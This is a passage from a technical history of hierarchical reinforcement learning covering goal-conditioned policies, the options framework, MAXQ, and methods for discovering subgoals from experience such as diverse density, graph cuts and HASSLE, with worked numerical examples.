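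Matthews and colleagues extended this from places on a screen to any finite list of goals. They tested it in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each attempt, with 512 goals ranging from collecting one piece of wood to making a diamond pickaxe. Updating all 512 goals slowed training by only 34% compared with updating one, and was 264 times as fast as relabelling every step with each goal in turn. Agents trained this way also reached more goals than those trained with methods that updated one or a few. But in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, the method did worse than the same learning algorithm with hindsight experience replay.

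The weakness is that the network has no information about which goal the agent is pursuing. It has to divide its capacity among all the goals, and it often did worse than ordinary methods on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained a second network with the goal as an input and used the first to guide it. When the goal was to collect a piece of coal, the first network learned early to succeed some of the time, which gave the second its first successes to learn from. The second then became much better at collecting coal, although a network of that kind never learned to do it without the guide.

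This approach still requires a finite list of goals, as Kaelbling's table did. Matthews and colleagues wrote the list of 512 themselves.

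## The options framework and what it took from the earlier designs, 1999

By the late 1990s, researchers had published many ways for an agent to choose among long courses of action, often with their own notation and assumptions. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) looked for the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that would cover them all. They called a course of action an option. A goal-conditioned policy can be rewritten as a set of options, although an option doesn't need a goal and nothing in its definition corresponds to a command.

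### The three parts of an option

An option o = ⟨I, π, β⟩ consists of

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π(a | s), which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β(s), the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s.

In the corridor of eleven squares, the option "go to 5" can start on any square except 5. Its policy steps right from the squares below 5 and left from those above, and β is 1 at square 5 and 0 elsewhere. Sutton and colleagues give the example of an option for docking a robot with its battery charger. This option can start only where the charger is in view, and it ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The designer therefore needs a docking policy for only a small part of the world.

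A single action also counts as an option, one that always ends after one step. The higher controller is a policy over options, μ(o | s), which can choose either single actions or options that last many steps.

If β depends only on the current state, an option can't time out after 20 steps. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose actions and endings may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. The command "go three squares east" needs this too, because whether the agent has finished depends on the square where it started.

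### Decisions that last for different lengths of time

The corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and every action takes one time step. In a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), actions can take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues show in a theorem that, for any MDP and any fixed set of options, if a controller chooses only among those options and runs each one to its end, its decision problem is an SMDP.

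The proof is short. An SMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state-action pair, an expected reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. The states are those of the MDP, and the actions are the options. The MDP and each option's π and β determine the expected rewards and the joint distributions.

The theorem is useful because mathematicians had already worked out how to plan and learn in SMDPs. Q-learning, for instance, needs only a small change:

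Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ^k max_o′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here the option o started in state s and ended in s′ after k steps, and r is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. This update produces the values for the corridor trip with a subgoal at square 5. "Go to 10" reaches the reward on its fifth step, so r = 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and with α = 0.5 its entry rises to 0.328. On the next trip, "go to 5" receives no reward but ends after five steps on a square with value 0.328, so its entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9⁵ × 0.328 = 0.097.

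The values converge under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, but to those of the best policy that uses only the given options. If the options leave out something the task requires, the agent can't make up for it. The convergence theorem also assumes that the options stay fixed. It doesn't apply when the lower policy is still learning, because the upper level then faces the same non-stationarity as in the feudal hierarchy.

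### Planning room by room

Sutton and colleagues tested the framework in a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. An action moved the agent in the intended direction two times out of three, and otherwise in one of the other directions. They supplied two options for each room, one for each of its hallways, which made eight.

Their planning method started with the correct value for the goal and 0 for all other squares. Each round, it recalculated every square's value from the values of the squares its choices led to. With single actions, accurate values spread one square farther from the goal per round. With the hallway options and a goal in a hallway, every square in the two adjacent rooms had an accurate value after one round, and every square in the grid had one after two.

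A goal in a hallway is a favourable case, as Sutton and colleagues point out, because some of the options end there. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could not solve the task. Planning with both options and single actions spread the values one square at a time for two rounds, until the values reached a hallway, and then room by room. By the fourth round, the values were close to correct everywhere.

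Learning by trial and error showed the same pattern. Agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even in their first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking from one hallway to another. Sutton and colleagues also cite a 1998 finding by Hauskrecht and others that adding options can slow planning if the initial values are too high.

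### One option for each goal

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) becomes a family of options with one member o_g for each goal g:

- I_g contains every state except g;
- π_g(a | s) = π(a | s, g);
- β_g(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

The corridor has eleven such options. Sending the command g is now the same as choosing the option o_g, so a higher controller that sends goals is a policy over options.

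Feudal commands can be written as options in a similar way. In the small maze, the north-west manager's behaviour under the command "east" is an option that can start on any of the manager's four squares and ends when the agent leaves them. The hallway options have the same form, since they start inside a room and end outside it, though Sutton and colleagues don't draw this comparison.

In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues give a general way to treat feudal methods as options. A single worker policy π(a | s, g) provides every option's policy, every option can start anywhere, and each one ends when the agent reaches the goal or after a fixed number of steps, H. Counting steps makes an option semi-Markov. An option that instead ends with probability 1/H at every step needs no count and still lasts H steps on average, but its length varies a lot. With H = 10, one option in ten ends after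 a single step, and about one in eight lasts for more than 20.

The recipe is based on later feudal systems, in which one network is the worker everywhere. Dayan and Hinton's managers had separate tables and worked only in their own regions, so their options would have much smaller initiation sets. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may feel that the language of options misrepresents them.

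Translating options into goal commands works less well than the reverse. "Walk along the wall for ten steps" is a valid option, but it has no particular goal state. Dietterich considered it an advantage that a designer can define options by an amount of effort instead of a result.

### What the translation leaves out

Commands that vary continuously, such as a point on a map or a direction of travel, would require infinitely many options. A table would need an entry for each option in every state, and computing max_o′ in the update would mean searching all of them. The 1999 definition also treats options as separate items, so practice at "go to 5" has no effect on "go to 5.1". Klissarov and colleagues give each option an identifier, which can be a goal or a vector, and train one policy that takes the identifier as an input, which in effect adds the goal input back to the framework. Similar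 identifiers can then lead to similar behaviour.

Reward hiding is also not part of the definition, because an option has no reward of its own. When a feudal sub-manager reaches the goal by disobeying the command "east", the top manager leaves its entry for "east" unchanged. The option-level update would raise the entry, because running the option led to a reward. The higher value is correct if the option will always behave that way, as the SMDP theorem assumes, but it will soon be misleading if the sub-manager is still learning to obey.

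The theorem also requires that the result of an option depend only on the option and its starting state. A feudal manager that can see only which quarter the agent is in doesn't know that state, as the maze with a wall inside one quarter showed. Sutton and colleagues allow an option to use more detail than the controller that selects it, but they don't work out how much detail the controller can safely ignore, and they list this among the issues that remained incompletely understood.

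### Subgoal values

The hallway options came with finished policies. Sutton and colleagues also show how an agent can learn such policies. The designer chooses a set G of states in which the option ends and gives each of them a subgoal value g(s), which expresses how desirable it is to end there. A separate table Q_g then learns the option's policy:

Q_g(s, a) ← Q_g(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q_g(s′, b) − Q_g(s, a) ] if s′ is not in G

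Q_g(s, a) ← Q_g(s, a) + α [ r + γ g(s′) − Q_g(s, a) ] if s′ is in G

For a hallway option, the target hallway had a subgoal value of 1, and the room's other hallway and everything else outside the room had a value of 0. The agent moved at random, and the same experience trained all eight options. In 30 repetitions, the learned values reliably approached the correct ones.

The option's policy learns from both the subgoal value and the ordinary reward r, so this is not strict reward hiding. The hallway experiment did not show the difference because all its ordinary rewards were zero. Suppose there are two routes to the hallway. One takes four steps but crosses a puddle on the second, with a penalty of 0.3, and the other takes six dry steps. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9⁴ − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.386 and the dry one 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the option learns to walk around the puddle. A feudal sub-manager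 rewarded only for reaching the hallway would take the short route through the puddle.

Learning about several subgoals from the same steps resembles Kaelbling's all-goals updating, but with eight goals instead of treating every state as a goal. Sutton and colleagues cite her among the earlier researchers who did this.

They also describe intra-option learning, a related method for options whose policies are already fixed. It estimates how useful each option is for the main task, and each step updates every option that would have chosen the same action. In the corridor, a step right from square 7 updates "go to 8", "go to 9" and "go to 10", but not "go to 5". Kaelbling's method would use the step for goal 5 as well. In the four rooms, an agent that took only single random actions learned the values of the hallway options without ever selecting them. Sutton and colleagues proved that the method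 converges for options with deterministic policies, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Neither method produces new subgoals. Sutton and colleagues write that they "do not address the larger question of the source of the subgoals", and their conclusion lists this question as unsolved.

### Leaving an option early

The SMDP theorem applies to call-and-return, in which an option always runs to its end. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent can usually do better by reconsidering on the way. Let V^μ(s) be the value of choosing a new option in state s with the policy μ, and let Q^μ(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o to its end and following μ after that. The agent interrupts o whenever

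Q^μ(s, o) < V^μ(s)

According to the interruption theorem, interrupting an option whenever a new choice is worth more never lowers the value of any state, and it raises the value of every state from which the agent has some chance of interrupting. To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only the first option and must then return to its old behaviour. It does at least as well as before, because it interrupts only where a new choice is worth more. The same argument applies to the second option, the third and so on.

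In the main example, an agent has to cross a flat area in steps of length 0.01, with a reward of −1 for each step. It has seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark and can start only within a certain distance of that landmark. One landmark is at the goal.

| Behaviour | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Walks all the way to each landmark | 600 |
| Switches to the next landmark when that looks better | 474 |
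| Best possible path with single steps | 425 |

Interruption saves 126 of the 175 steps the committed agent wastes. It requires hardly any extra computation, because the planner has already calculated the values the agent compares.

In another example, a controller has to push an object from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the object to a stop at position 1, and the other can take it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to a stop at 2. If the controller finishes the first option, it has to brake the object at position 1 and then speed it up again, which takes more than 200 steps in total. Interrupting the first option to switch to the second reduces the total to 121.

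Sutton, Singh and colleagues (1998), in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, tried the method on a larger problem, in which an aircraft has to observe as many sites as possible and return before it runs out of fuel. Clouds can hide a site and later clear. The problem has about 24.3 billion combinations of state and action, but only 874,800 of state and option if the options are flights to particular sites. Over 100 simulated missions, the aircraft earned significantly more when it could interrupt flights than when it had to complete them. Both methods did better than a planner that assumed the weather would stay the same and replanned whenever it changed.

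If the agent has to learn values from experience, allowing interruption means it has more of them to learn. Dietterich points out that a controller that always runs an option to its end needs values only for states where an option can start or end, whereas one that may interrupt needs them for every state along the way.

The theorem also assumes that the agent compares correct values. HDG, Kaelbling's landmark method, calculates its routes as if the agent always reached each landmark exactly, which is only approximately true when actions can go wrong. So the theorem doesn't strictly cover her algorithm, though it does explain why turning early towards the next landmark tends to help.

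### Two costs of commitment, 2026

An agent that interrupts its options still uses values that a planner or learner calculated for a committed agent. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the loss from carrying out commands to the end from the loss from training the higher controller on the assumption that it will do so. In their example, an agent crosses a small grid in which one square has a 50% chance of moving it an extra step. These are the average numbers of steps to the goal:

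| The higher controller learned to | Runs every command to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Run every command to its end | 12 | 11 |
| Choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first controller choose a new command at every step saves one step, and training a second controller to act this way saves three more. The second controller does worst if it has to complete its commands, because it learned to rely on being able to switch commands partway through.

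In the landmark example, interruption removes only the first kind of loss. Training does not account for all of the remaining 49 steps. The best path takes 425 steps, each of which can go in any direction, and a controller that can only head for one of seven landmarks may be unable to match it.

Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step never makes a two-level hierarchy perform worse if the higher controller has learned the best policy for its original way of acting. With more levels, they also require that the top controller can directly choose anything the levels below it can choose. Otherwise, taking back control early can make the result worse. A three-level feudal maze doesn't meet this condition, since the top manager can't send commands directly to the managers of the smallest blocks.

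In their main experiments, agents learned eight options in a four-room grid with option-critic, a later method that learns both the policies and the endings of options from the task's reward. Random events sometimes moved the agent to a neighbouring square or, in a harder version, to any free square in the grid. When such events had a probability of one third, the average numbers of steps were as follows:

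| Random moves | Committed agent | Same agent, choosing at every step | Agent trained to choose at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a neighbouring square | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| To any free square | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The methods' averages ranked in the same order in all twelve versions of the experiment, though in some versions the ten trained agents differed from one another more than the methods did.

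The agents in the last column still completed their options during training. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned less well, apparently because an agent that stays with one option travels farther and sees more of the grid. Liu and Jing therefore let the agent complete its options while it collects experience, but train the higher controller towards r + γ max_o′ Q(s′, o′) after every step, as if it could choose again each time.

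They also tested hierarchical actor-critic, whose commands are goals. Without retraining, choosing a new goal at every step raised the success rate of a simulated four-legged robot from 49.1% to 72.1% in a randomised task, but only from 91.7% to 94.0% in the standard version. This is consistent with the benefit coming from reacting to surprises. For a simulated running robot, the gains were small compared with the differences between training runs.

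### MAXQ, a parallel design

Dietterich's MAXQ, first presented in 1998, keeps more of the feudal idea than options do, because a lower level learns to do a task set by a higher one. A programmer divides the main task into subtasks. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward based on how desirable each possible ending is. The system learns a policy for every subtask, whereas users of options at the time usually supplied the policies.

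Dietterich's example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It has to fetch a passenger from one of four marked places and take them to another. Every action gives a reward of -1, and delivering the passenger gives a reward of 20. The main task uses the subtasks "get" and "put", both of which use "navigate to t", where t is one of the marked places. The parameter t has the same function as a goal input.

MAXQ divides the value of choosing subtask a within task i into two parts:

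Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward the agent can expect while a runs, and C is what it can expect afterwards, until i is complete. If fetching the passenger takes three moves and a pickup, V = −4. If the rest of the task takes five moves and a drop-off and then earns 20, C = 14. The total is 10.

In this example, V doesn't depend on the destination, so the "get" subtask can leave the destination out of its table. Dayan and Hinton had relied on information hiding without proof that it was safe. Dietterich identified five conditions under which a subtask can ignore part of the state, and he proved that learning still converges under those conditions.

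It converges to what he calls a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is optimal given the policies of the subtasks below it, but the overall policy may not be the best that the hierarchy allows. Suppose a room has two doors and the subtask is to leave it, with the same pseudo-reward for both. The agent learns to use the nearer door, even when the other one is much closer to the final goal. The feudal command "go south" had the same weakness. A programmer could give the doors different pseudo-rewards, but would have to guess how valuable each door is. Recursive optimality does let the agent reuse the same skill for leaving the room wherever the goal is.

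Dietterich also reports that MAXQ did better than feudal learning on Dayan and Hinton's task. He attributes this to how MAXQ divides values. A MAXQ controller adds the reward expected during a subtask to the reward expected from finishing its own task afterwards, while a feudal manager uses only the values learned at its own level.

### Documented debts and resemblances

Sutton and colleagues state openly that all their results had precursors, and they describe their own contribution as a simpler and more general treatment. The mathematical foundation came from earlier work on SMDPs, including Parr's 1998 thesis, which contains a detailed proof of a very similar theorem. Their references to the early designs that used commands or subgoals are much more uneven:

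| Earlier work | How the 1999 paper refers to it |
|---|---|
| Kaelbling's landmark method | Possibly the first demonstration that interruption helps, and an earlier case of learning about many subgoals at once |
| Singh's modules and gate | One of many sources for the theory of planning and learning with options |
| Feudal reinforcement learning | One of 29 references for earlier ways of using long courses of action |
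| Schmidhuber's sequence chunker, and HQ-learning by Wiering and Schmidhuber | Two more of these 29 references |
| Schmidhuber's goal inputs and subgoal generator | No reference |

The options framework draws most clearly on Kaelbling's work. In their 1998 paper, Sutton and colleagues wrote that they were "generalizing prior work by Kaelbling", and the interruption theorem is that generalisation. Both papers cite only her hierarchical method, not the separate paper in which she introduced all-goals updating.

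The options framework resembles feudal learning, but the record doesn't show that it borrowed anything specific from it. The earlier designs' influence on MAXQ is much better documented. Dietterich names Singh, Kaelbling, and Dayan and Hinton among those whose way of defining subtasks he built on, and he writes that HDG "directly inspired" his version of interruption.

The two works by Schmidhuber in the 1999 paper's reference list have little to do with his subgoal generator. The sequence chunker, from 1991, is a stack of networks that compresses information and doesn't send commands. Each level passes on only what it failed to predict, so the level above receives a shorter sequence. HQ-learning, from 1997, divides a task among several learners that take control one after another.

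In the 2026 version of his retrospective, Schmidhuber dates both "Gradient Descent Finds Subgoals for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" and "Goal-Defining Commands as Extra NN Inputs" to 1990 (NN stands for neural network). His 1990 overview describes both ideas, which confirms the dates and places them two years before the feudal paper and three before Kaelbling's. The phrase "hierarchical reinforcement learning" fits the general design better than the published experiments, in which the lower level did not learn from reward. The broader idea of setting tasks for a lower level is older, and Dayan and Hinton trace it to 1987.

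The options framework contains neither of the two ideas that Schmidhuber dates to 1990. Its subgoals come from the designer, and each option has its own policy instead of sharing one that takes the goal as an input. Sutton and colleagues knew some of Schmidhuber's work and may have read more of it than they cited, but its earlier date alone doesn't show that it influenced the framework.

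## Subgoals found from experience: doorways and clusters, 2001–2004

The designers of the four-room grid could see from a floor plan that hallways make good subgoals. An agent without a floor plan has to find subgoals in its record of where it has been, and between 2001 and 2004 researchers developed two ways to do this. One is to look for bottlenecks, which are places such as doorways that many routes share. The other is to group the agent's observations and treat each group as a possible subgoal.

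Bruce Digney proposed in 1998 that an agent should aim for states it visits often or where the reward rises steeply. But an agent wandering around a room crosses the middle many times and the doorway perhaps once. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, McGovern and Barto (2001) therefore looked for states that occur on successful paths but not on failed ones.

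### Five trips through two rooms

As an invented example, two rooms of 3 by 3 squares lie side by side with a wall between them. The columns are a to g from west to east, and the rows are 1 to 3 from north to south. The only way through the wall is the doorway at d2. The agent starts at a1 and can move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally. It has nine moves to reach the goal at g3. Its record contains five trips:

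- Success: a1, b1, b2, b1, b2, c3, d2, e2, f3, g3
- Success: a1, b2, a2, b2, c1, d2, e1, f2, g3
- Success: a1, a2, b3, c2, d2, e3, f3, g3
- Failure: a1, b2, b1, b2, a3, b3, b2, c2, b2, c1
- Failure: a1, a2, b2, c3, b3, a2, b1, c1, c2, b3

| Square | All visits | Successful trips through it | Failed trips through it | Diverse density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (start) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| b2 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
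| d2 (doorway) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| f3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| g3 (goal) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

Counting every visit would make b2 the subgoal, although it's just a square in the middle of the first room. If each successful trip counts a square at most once, the doorway ties with the start and the goal.

The last column shows the measure that McGovern and Barto used, which comes from a kind of learning problem where a label applies to a whole collection of items. Here, a trip is a collection of observations and its label is success or failure. A good subgoal should match at least one observation in every success and none in any failure. The diverse density of a candidate t is

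DD(t) = ∏_successes [ 1 − ∏_j (1 − p_j) ] × ∏_failures ∏_j (1 − p_j)

where p_j, a number from 0 to 1, expresses how closely the j-th observation of a trip matches t. It falls off along a bell curve with distance. The table uses p = e^(−4d²), where d is the distance in squares, so an exact match counts as 1 and a neighbouring square as 0.018. Every successful trip went through the doorway, so each of the first three factors is 1. Both failed trips went through c2, right next to the doorway, and each of them multiplies the score by about 0.98.

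The goal will always score higher than the doorway, because every successful trip ends there and no failed trip does. The start is ruled out only because failed trips begin there too. McGovern and Barto used no failed trips in their two-room test, and under that rule the start would also score 1. Neither place makes a useful subgoal, because the agent is already at the start and reaching the goal is the original task. The program therefore excludes the squares around both, and a person has to decide how large an area to leave out.

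### From a doorway to an option

After every trip, the program recalculates which states have the highest diverse density (the peaks). Early peaks are unreliable, so it keeps a running score c̄ for each state and replaces it with λ(c̄ + 1) whenever the state is a peak. With λ = 0.9, the score of a state that is a peak every time goes from 0.9 to 1.71 to 2.44 and approaches 9. A state whose score passes a threshold becomes the subgoal of a new option.

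The option can start in any state that the agent visited within n steps before reaching the subgoal on a stored trip. It ends when the agent reaches the subgoal or leaves this set of states. Its policy learns from a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the end, regardless of the task's own reward, which amounts to reward hiding. Because leaving the set also ends the option, the designer can add a penalty for leaving to keep the policy from learning to escape by the nearest exit. The policy first trains on the stored trips through experience replay.

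McGovern and Barto tested the method in a two-room grid of 21 by 10 squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction. The agent could create one option per run, and over 30 runs it most often picked squares near the doorway as subgoals. It added the option after about 20 trips, then learned more than one standard deviation faster than an agent with only single moves.

In two further tests, McGovern and Barto gave agents without options the same amount of experience replay, to see whether the extra practice explained the gain. Replay over the whole grid helped less than the option did, but replay limited to the states where the option could start helped almost as much. On the first task, then, most of the gain came from practice in reaching the doorway rather than from the option itself.

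The option mattered more when McGovern and Barto changed the task by moving the goal to another corner and making moves less reliable. Agents that kept their old option learned the new task much faster than agents with only single moves. Agents that kept all or part of their old value table did far worse, presumably because the old values still led them towards the old corner.

McGovern and Barto also tried the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ball and put it down near a wall without touching the wall. The robot had sonar, a gripper and a simple camera. In most of the 30 runs, the method found the subgoal of having the ball close and straight ahead, which shows that a bottleneck need not be a place. But they had restricted the search to two numbers, the width of the ball in the camera image and its distance from the centre. They did not measure whether the subgoal made the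 robot learn faster.

### When a good path counts as a failure

Suppose that on a sixth trip in the small example, the agent goes through the doorway but runs out of time at e1. The whole trip is labeled a failure, even though the agent did the most useful thing it could have done in the first room. Because this failed trip contains d2, the doorway's diverse density drops from 0.96 to 0.

*Improved Automatic Discovery of Subgoals for Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kretchmar, Feil and Bansal, 2003) reports this problem with the method on a larger two-room task. More experience made the problem worse, because each additional failed trip could rule out the doorway. The method also worked only with carefully chosen settings, such as the number and length of the trips and when to start recording them. McGovern and Barto had recognised the danger that useful states would appear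 on failed trips, and suggested giving failures less weight.

Kretchmar and colleagues instead discarded the unsuccessful trips. They removed all loops from the successful ones, then scored each state by multiplying the share of trips that pass through it by a distance score, which depends on how far the state is from both ends of the trip. In the example, the doorway comes closest to an end on trips of seven steps, where it is three steps from the goal. Its distance score is 2 × 3/7 = 0.86, while the start and the goal get 0. A bell curve then adjusts the distance scores so that states near the ends count for little but can still be chosen as subgoals.

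In a two-room grid with a doorway two squares long, one of the doorway squares scored highest. The agent ignored about 150 early trips, which tended to wander, and used the next 50. Kretchmar and colleagues did not test whether the resulting option helped the agent learn. Their score also rests on the assumption that good subgoals lie halfway along a path, so a doorway right next to the start would score low even if every route went through it.

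Diverse density can fail when there is a second doorway, even with correct labels. The formula multiplies over all successful trips, so a state that is far from even one of them scores close to zero. If half of the successful trips use each doorway, neither qualifies as a subgoal. Kretchmar and colleagues instead measure the share of successful trips that pass through a state, which falls only to a half for each doorway.

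### Cutting a graph in two

A program can also find doorways without using data on whether the agent succeeded. It draws a graph with a point for each state and a link for each move the agent has made between two states. The graph has many links within each room but few between rooms. The program looks for a cut that separates two densely connected regions and uses the states at the cut as subgoals.

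If the agent has tried every move in the example, each room has 20 internal links and the doorway has three links to each room, making 46 in all. Cutting off the left room removes three links, and so does cutting off the single corner square a1, so counting links is not enough to choose between them. A common measure called the normalised cut divides the number of cut links by the number of link ends on each side and adds the two results. This gives 3/43 + 3/49 = 0.13 for the left room and 3/3 + 3/89 = 1.03 for the corner. A lower number means a better cut, so the cut at the doorway is better.

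The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* list four papers from 2002 to 2005 that look for subgoals between densely connected regions. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) introduced one of these approaches, which builds its graph only from the agent's most recent experience. The graph therefore stays small even in a large world, and the agent can look for a doorway as soon as it has walked through one.

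Because a graph needs no labels, a failed trip through the doorway is as informative as a successful one. But the graph also contains no information about the task. If the left room in the example also had a door to a storeroom of the same size, that door would give an equally good cut. An agent that chose at random between the two doorway options would go to the wrong door half the time. McGovern and Barto's method would normally avoid the storeroom door, since successful trips don't need to pass through it. But they note that a subgoal that is useful at first can later keep the agent from finding a shorter path, and that some environments have no useful bottlenecks.

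The slides also mention methods that find states where certain variables change. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Moerman, 2009) describes one of these, Hengst's HEXQ (2002), using Dietterich's taxi. The taxi's position changes at almost every step, but whether it has a passenger changes rarely. HEXQ sorts the variables by how often they change, finds moves that can alter a slower one, such as picking up the passenger, and makes these moves the subgoals of the level below. This finds subgoals that don't look like doorways on a map, but it requires a state that already consists of separate, meaningful variables.

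### HASSLE: a list of subgoals made from observations

The methods so far add a few options to an agent's single actions. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Based on Subgoal Discovery and Subpolicy Specialization*, Bakker describes HASSLE, a full two-level hierarchy he developed with Schmidhuber. Its higher controller sends subgoals as commands, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 design, but picks them from a list. The reading list for the 2007 NIPS workshop *Hierarchical Organization of Behavior* groups the two designs as systems in which no teacher provides the subgoals.

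A clustering algorithm first sorts the agent's observations into groups that resemble one another. In an office building, a group might contain the observations from one room or one stretch of corridor. These clusters serve both as the states of the higher controller and as its possible subgoals. HASSLE then works as follows:

1. The higher controller receives the current cluster, S, and picks the cluster it "wants to see next", G.
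2. The program chooses one of a small, fixed set of lower policies, favouring those that have been good at reaching G.
3. That policy picks the individual actions until the agent enters another cluster or runs out of time.
4. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the new cluster is G, and 0 otherwise.
5. The program updates its record of how well this policy reaches G.
6. The higher controller learns from the reward that the task itself paid along the way.

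The record in step 5 is a table of what Bakker calls C-values, for "capability". In Moerman's version, each policy has a value for every pair of clusters. After a success that took Δt steps, the value moves towards 0.99^Δt, and after a failure it moves towards 0. For example, if a policy with a value of 0.91 succeeds in five steps, its value rises slightly towards 0.951.

No policy is assigned a task at the beginning. When a policy happens to reach a cluster, its C-value for that cluster rises, so the program chooses it for that cluster more often and it gets more practice. Moerman illustrates the outcome with six rooms in two rows. One policy has high values for all three moves from a southern room to the northern room above it, and another has high values for moves to the west. With 15 clusters there are 210 possible transitions, and if each had its own policy, the program would have to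 learn how to go through a door many times over.

In step 6, the higher controller updates its value for the cluster the agent actually reached, even if the controller had selected a different one. This is a form of relabelling, which hindsight experience replay used 13 years later to train goal-conditioned policies. Unlike a feudal manager, HASSLE's higher controller can therefore learn from trips on which the lower policy failed to reach the selected cluster. Most trips early in training fail in this way. The lower policy still gets no reward for them.

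### Offices and mazes

Bakker tested HASSLE on two large office navigation tasks, one of which had random elements. HASSLE learned significantly faster than several flat methods, some of which did not learn the tasks at all. The lower policies also specialised, with one used only for leaving rooms and another only for moving along corridors.

Moerman later ran HASSLE in a maze of the same size as one of the original ones, 68 by 48 squares with 15 high-level states, and in a winding maze where the agent had to fetch an object. He also tried a version with a filter, which gives a bonus to any high-level choice that has worked at least occasionally. These are the average numbers of steps to the goal after training, over a range of settings:

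| Task | Best possible | HASSLE | HASSLE with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed place, high-level γ = 0.95 | 54 | Below 70 to 180 | About 57 to reach at best, 61 on average |
| Reach a fixed place, high-level γ = 0.99 | 54 | About 57 at best, 61 on average | About the same |
| Fetch an object | 34 | Near 34 to 200 | 34 to 55 |

HASSLE can come close to the best possible result, but it is sensitive to its settings. The tests are weak evidence of how well it finds subgoals, because Moerman drew the regions himself to match the rooms and corridors.

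### Why the list of subgoals became a problem

The list of commands can grow quickly, as the task of fetching an object shows. The maze has only seven regions, but a high-level state combines the agent's region, the object's region and whether the agent is carrying the object. This makes 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 states and therefore 98 possible commands. The higher controller has 98 × 98 = 9,604 values to learn, and every lower policy has a table of C-values of the same size. The agent can't carry out most of the commands in one step. By contrast, an agent in a larger maze still has only four directions to move in.

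Moerman's filter steers the agent away from impossible commands only after it has tried them, and it requires another table of that size. It also doesn't solve a second problem, which is that the command for going north is "B" in room A but "D" in room C. Because these commands have nothing in common, a neural network can't easily learn that they are the same move. This also prevents a useful third level, since a middle-level policy that has learned to send "B" and "D" is useless in another part of the building.

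HABS, Moerman's successor to HASSLE, no longer uses clusters as commands. The higher controller picks one of the lower policies, so the number of choices stays the same however large the maze is. The lower policies then have no subgoal to be rewarded for reaching, so HABS gives each one a characteristic movement, a vector that starts out random. When a policy has moved the agent far enough, the program compares the agent's movement with all of these vectors. If the policy's own vector is the closest, the policy receives a reward and its vector shifts slightly towards the movement. In one of Moerman's examples, the vector (0.361, 0.051) shifts to (0.358, 0.048) after a movement of (0.25, −0.05). If another policy's vector is closer, or time runs out, the policy receives a penalty. Without the penalty for running out of time, policies could learn to stand still.

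In the 68-by-48 maze, HABS learned in about 250,000 steps, roughly as fast as HASSLE, and ended with just under 60 steps per trip. It therefore removed the growing list of commands without an obvious loss on this task. But its commands now specify kinds of movement and can no longer specify a particular place. HABS learns its own directions, and Moerman describes feudal learning, which has fixed compass directions, as HABS with the categories decided in advance. HABS also works only if differences between high-level states are meaningful, as they are for positions on a map.

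### What clusters hide, and what the agent has not yet seen

A clustering algorithm groups observations that look similar, even if they call for different actions. To a robot with a camera, a corridor looks almost the same whether or not it has a key in its gripper, but only with the key can it open the door at the end. If both situations fall into one cluster, the higher controller can't tell them apart. This is another form of the feudal problem of the wall inside a quarter. Bakker and Schmidhuber (2004) gave the higher controller a recurrent neural network as memory and showed in an experiment that this could overcome the problem. Memory helps if the robot observed the key being picked up earlier, unless the clusters hid that event too.

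Finer clusters would hide less but lengthen the list of commands. A designer who knows that the key matters can add it to the high-level state, as Moerman did with the object in his maze, but then a person must again decide what is important.

All of these methods can also find subgoals only where the agent has already been. The requirement is strictest for diverse density, because McGovern and Barto's agent has to reach the final goal several times using single actions before it has successful trips to compare. Subgoals therefore can't help with its first search for the goal, when it needs them most. Cutting a graph requires only that the agent has been on both sides of a doorway. Clustering can start with the first observations, and Moerman suggests adding new clusters as the agent comes across them. But a room the agent has never entered has no cluster, so the higher controller can't send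 it there until the agent has found the way in by accident.

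## Neural managers that learn their own goals, 2017–2019

HASSLE's higher controller chose its commands from a list of clusters, and that list grew with the size of the world. A neural network needs no list because it can output a command as a vector of numbers. Three systems from 2017 to 2019 used this approach, and in each one the higher controller learns which commands to give while the lower policy is still learning to carry them out. A fourth system from those years, option-critic, has no goals and trains its options only on the task's reward.

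### A direction as a command

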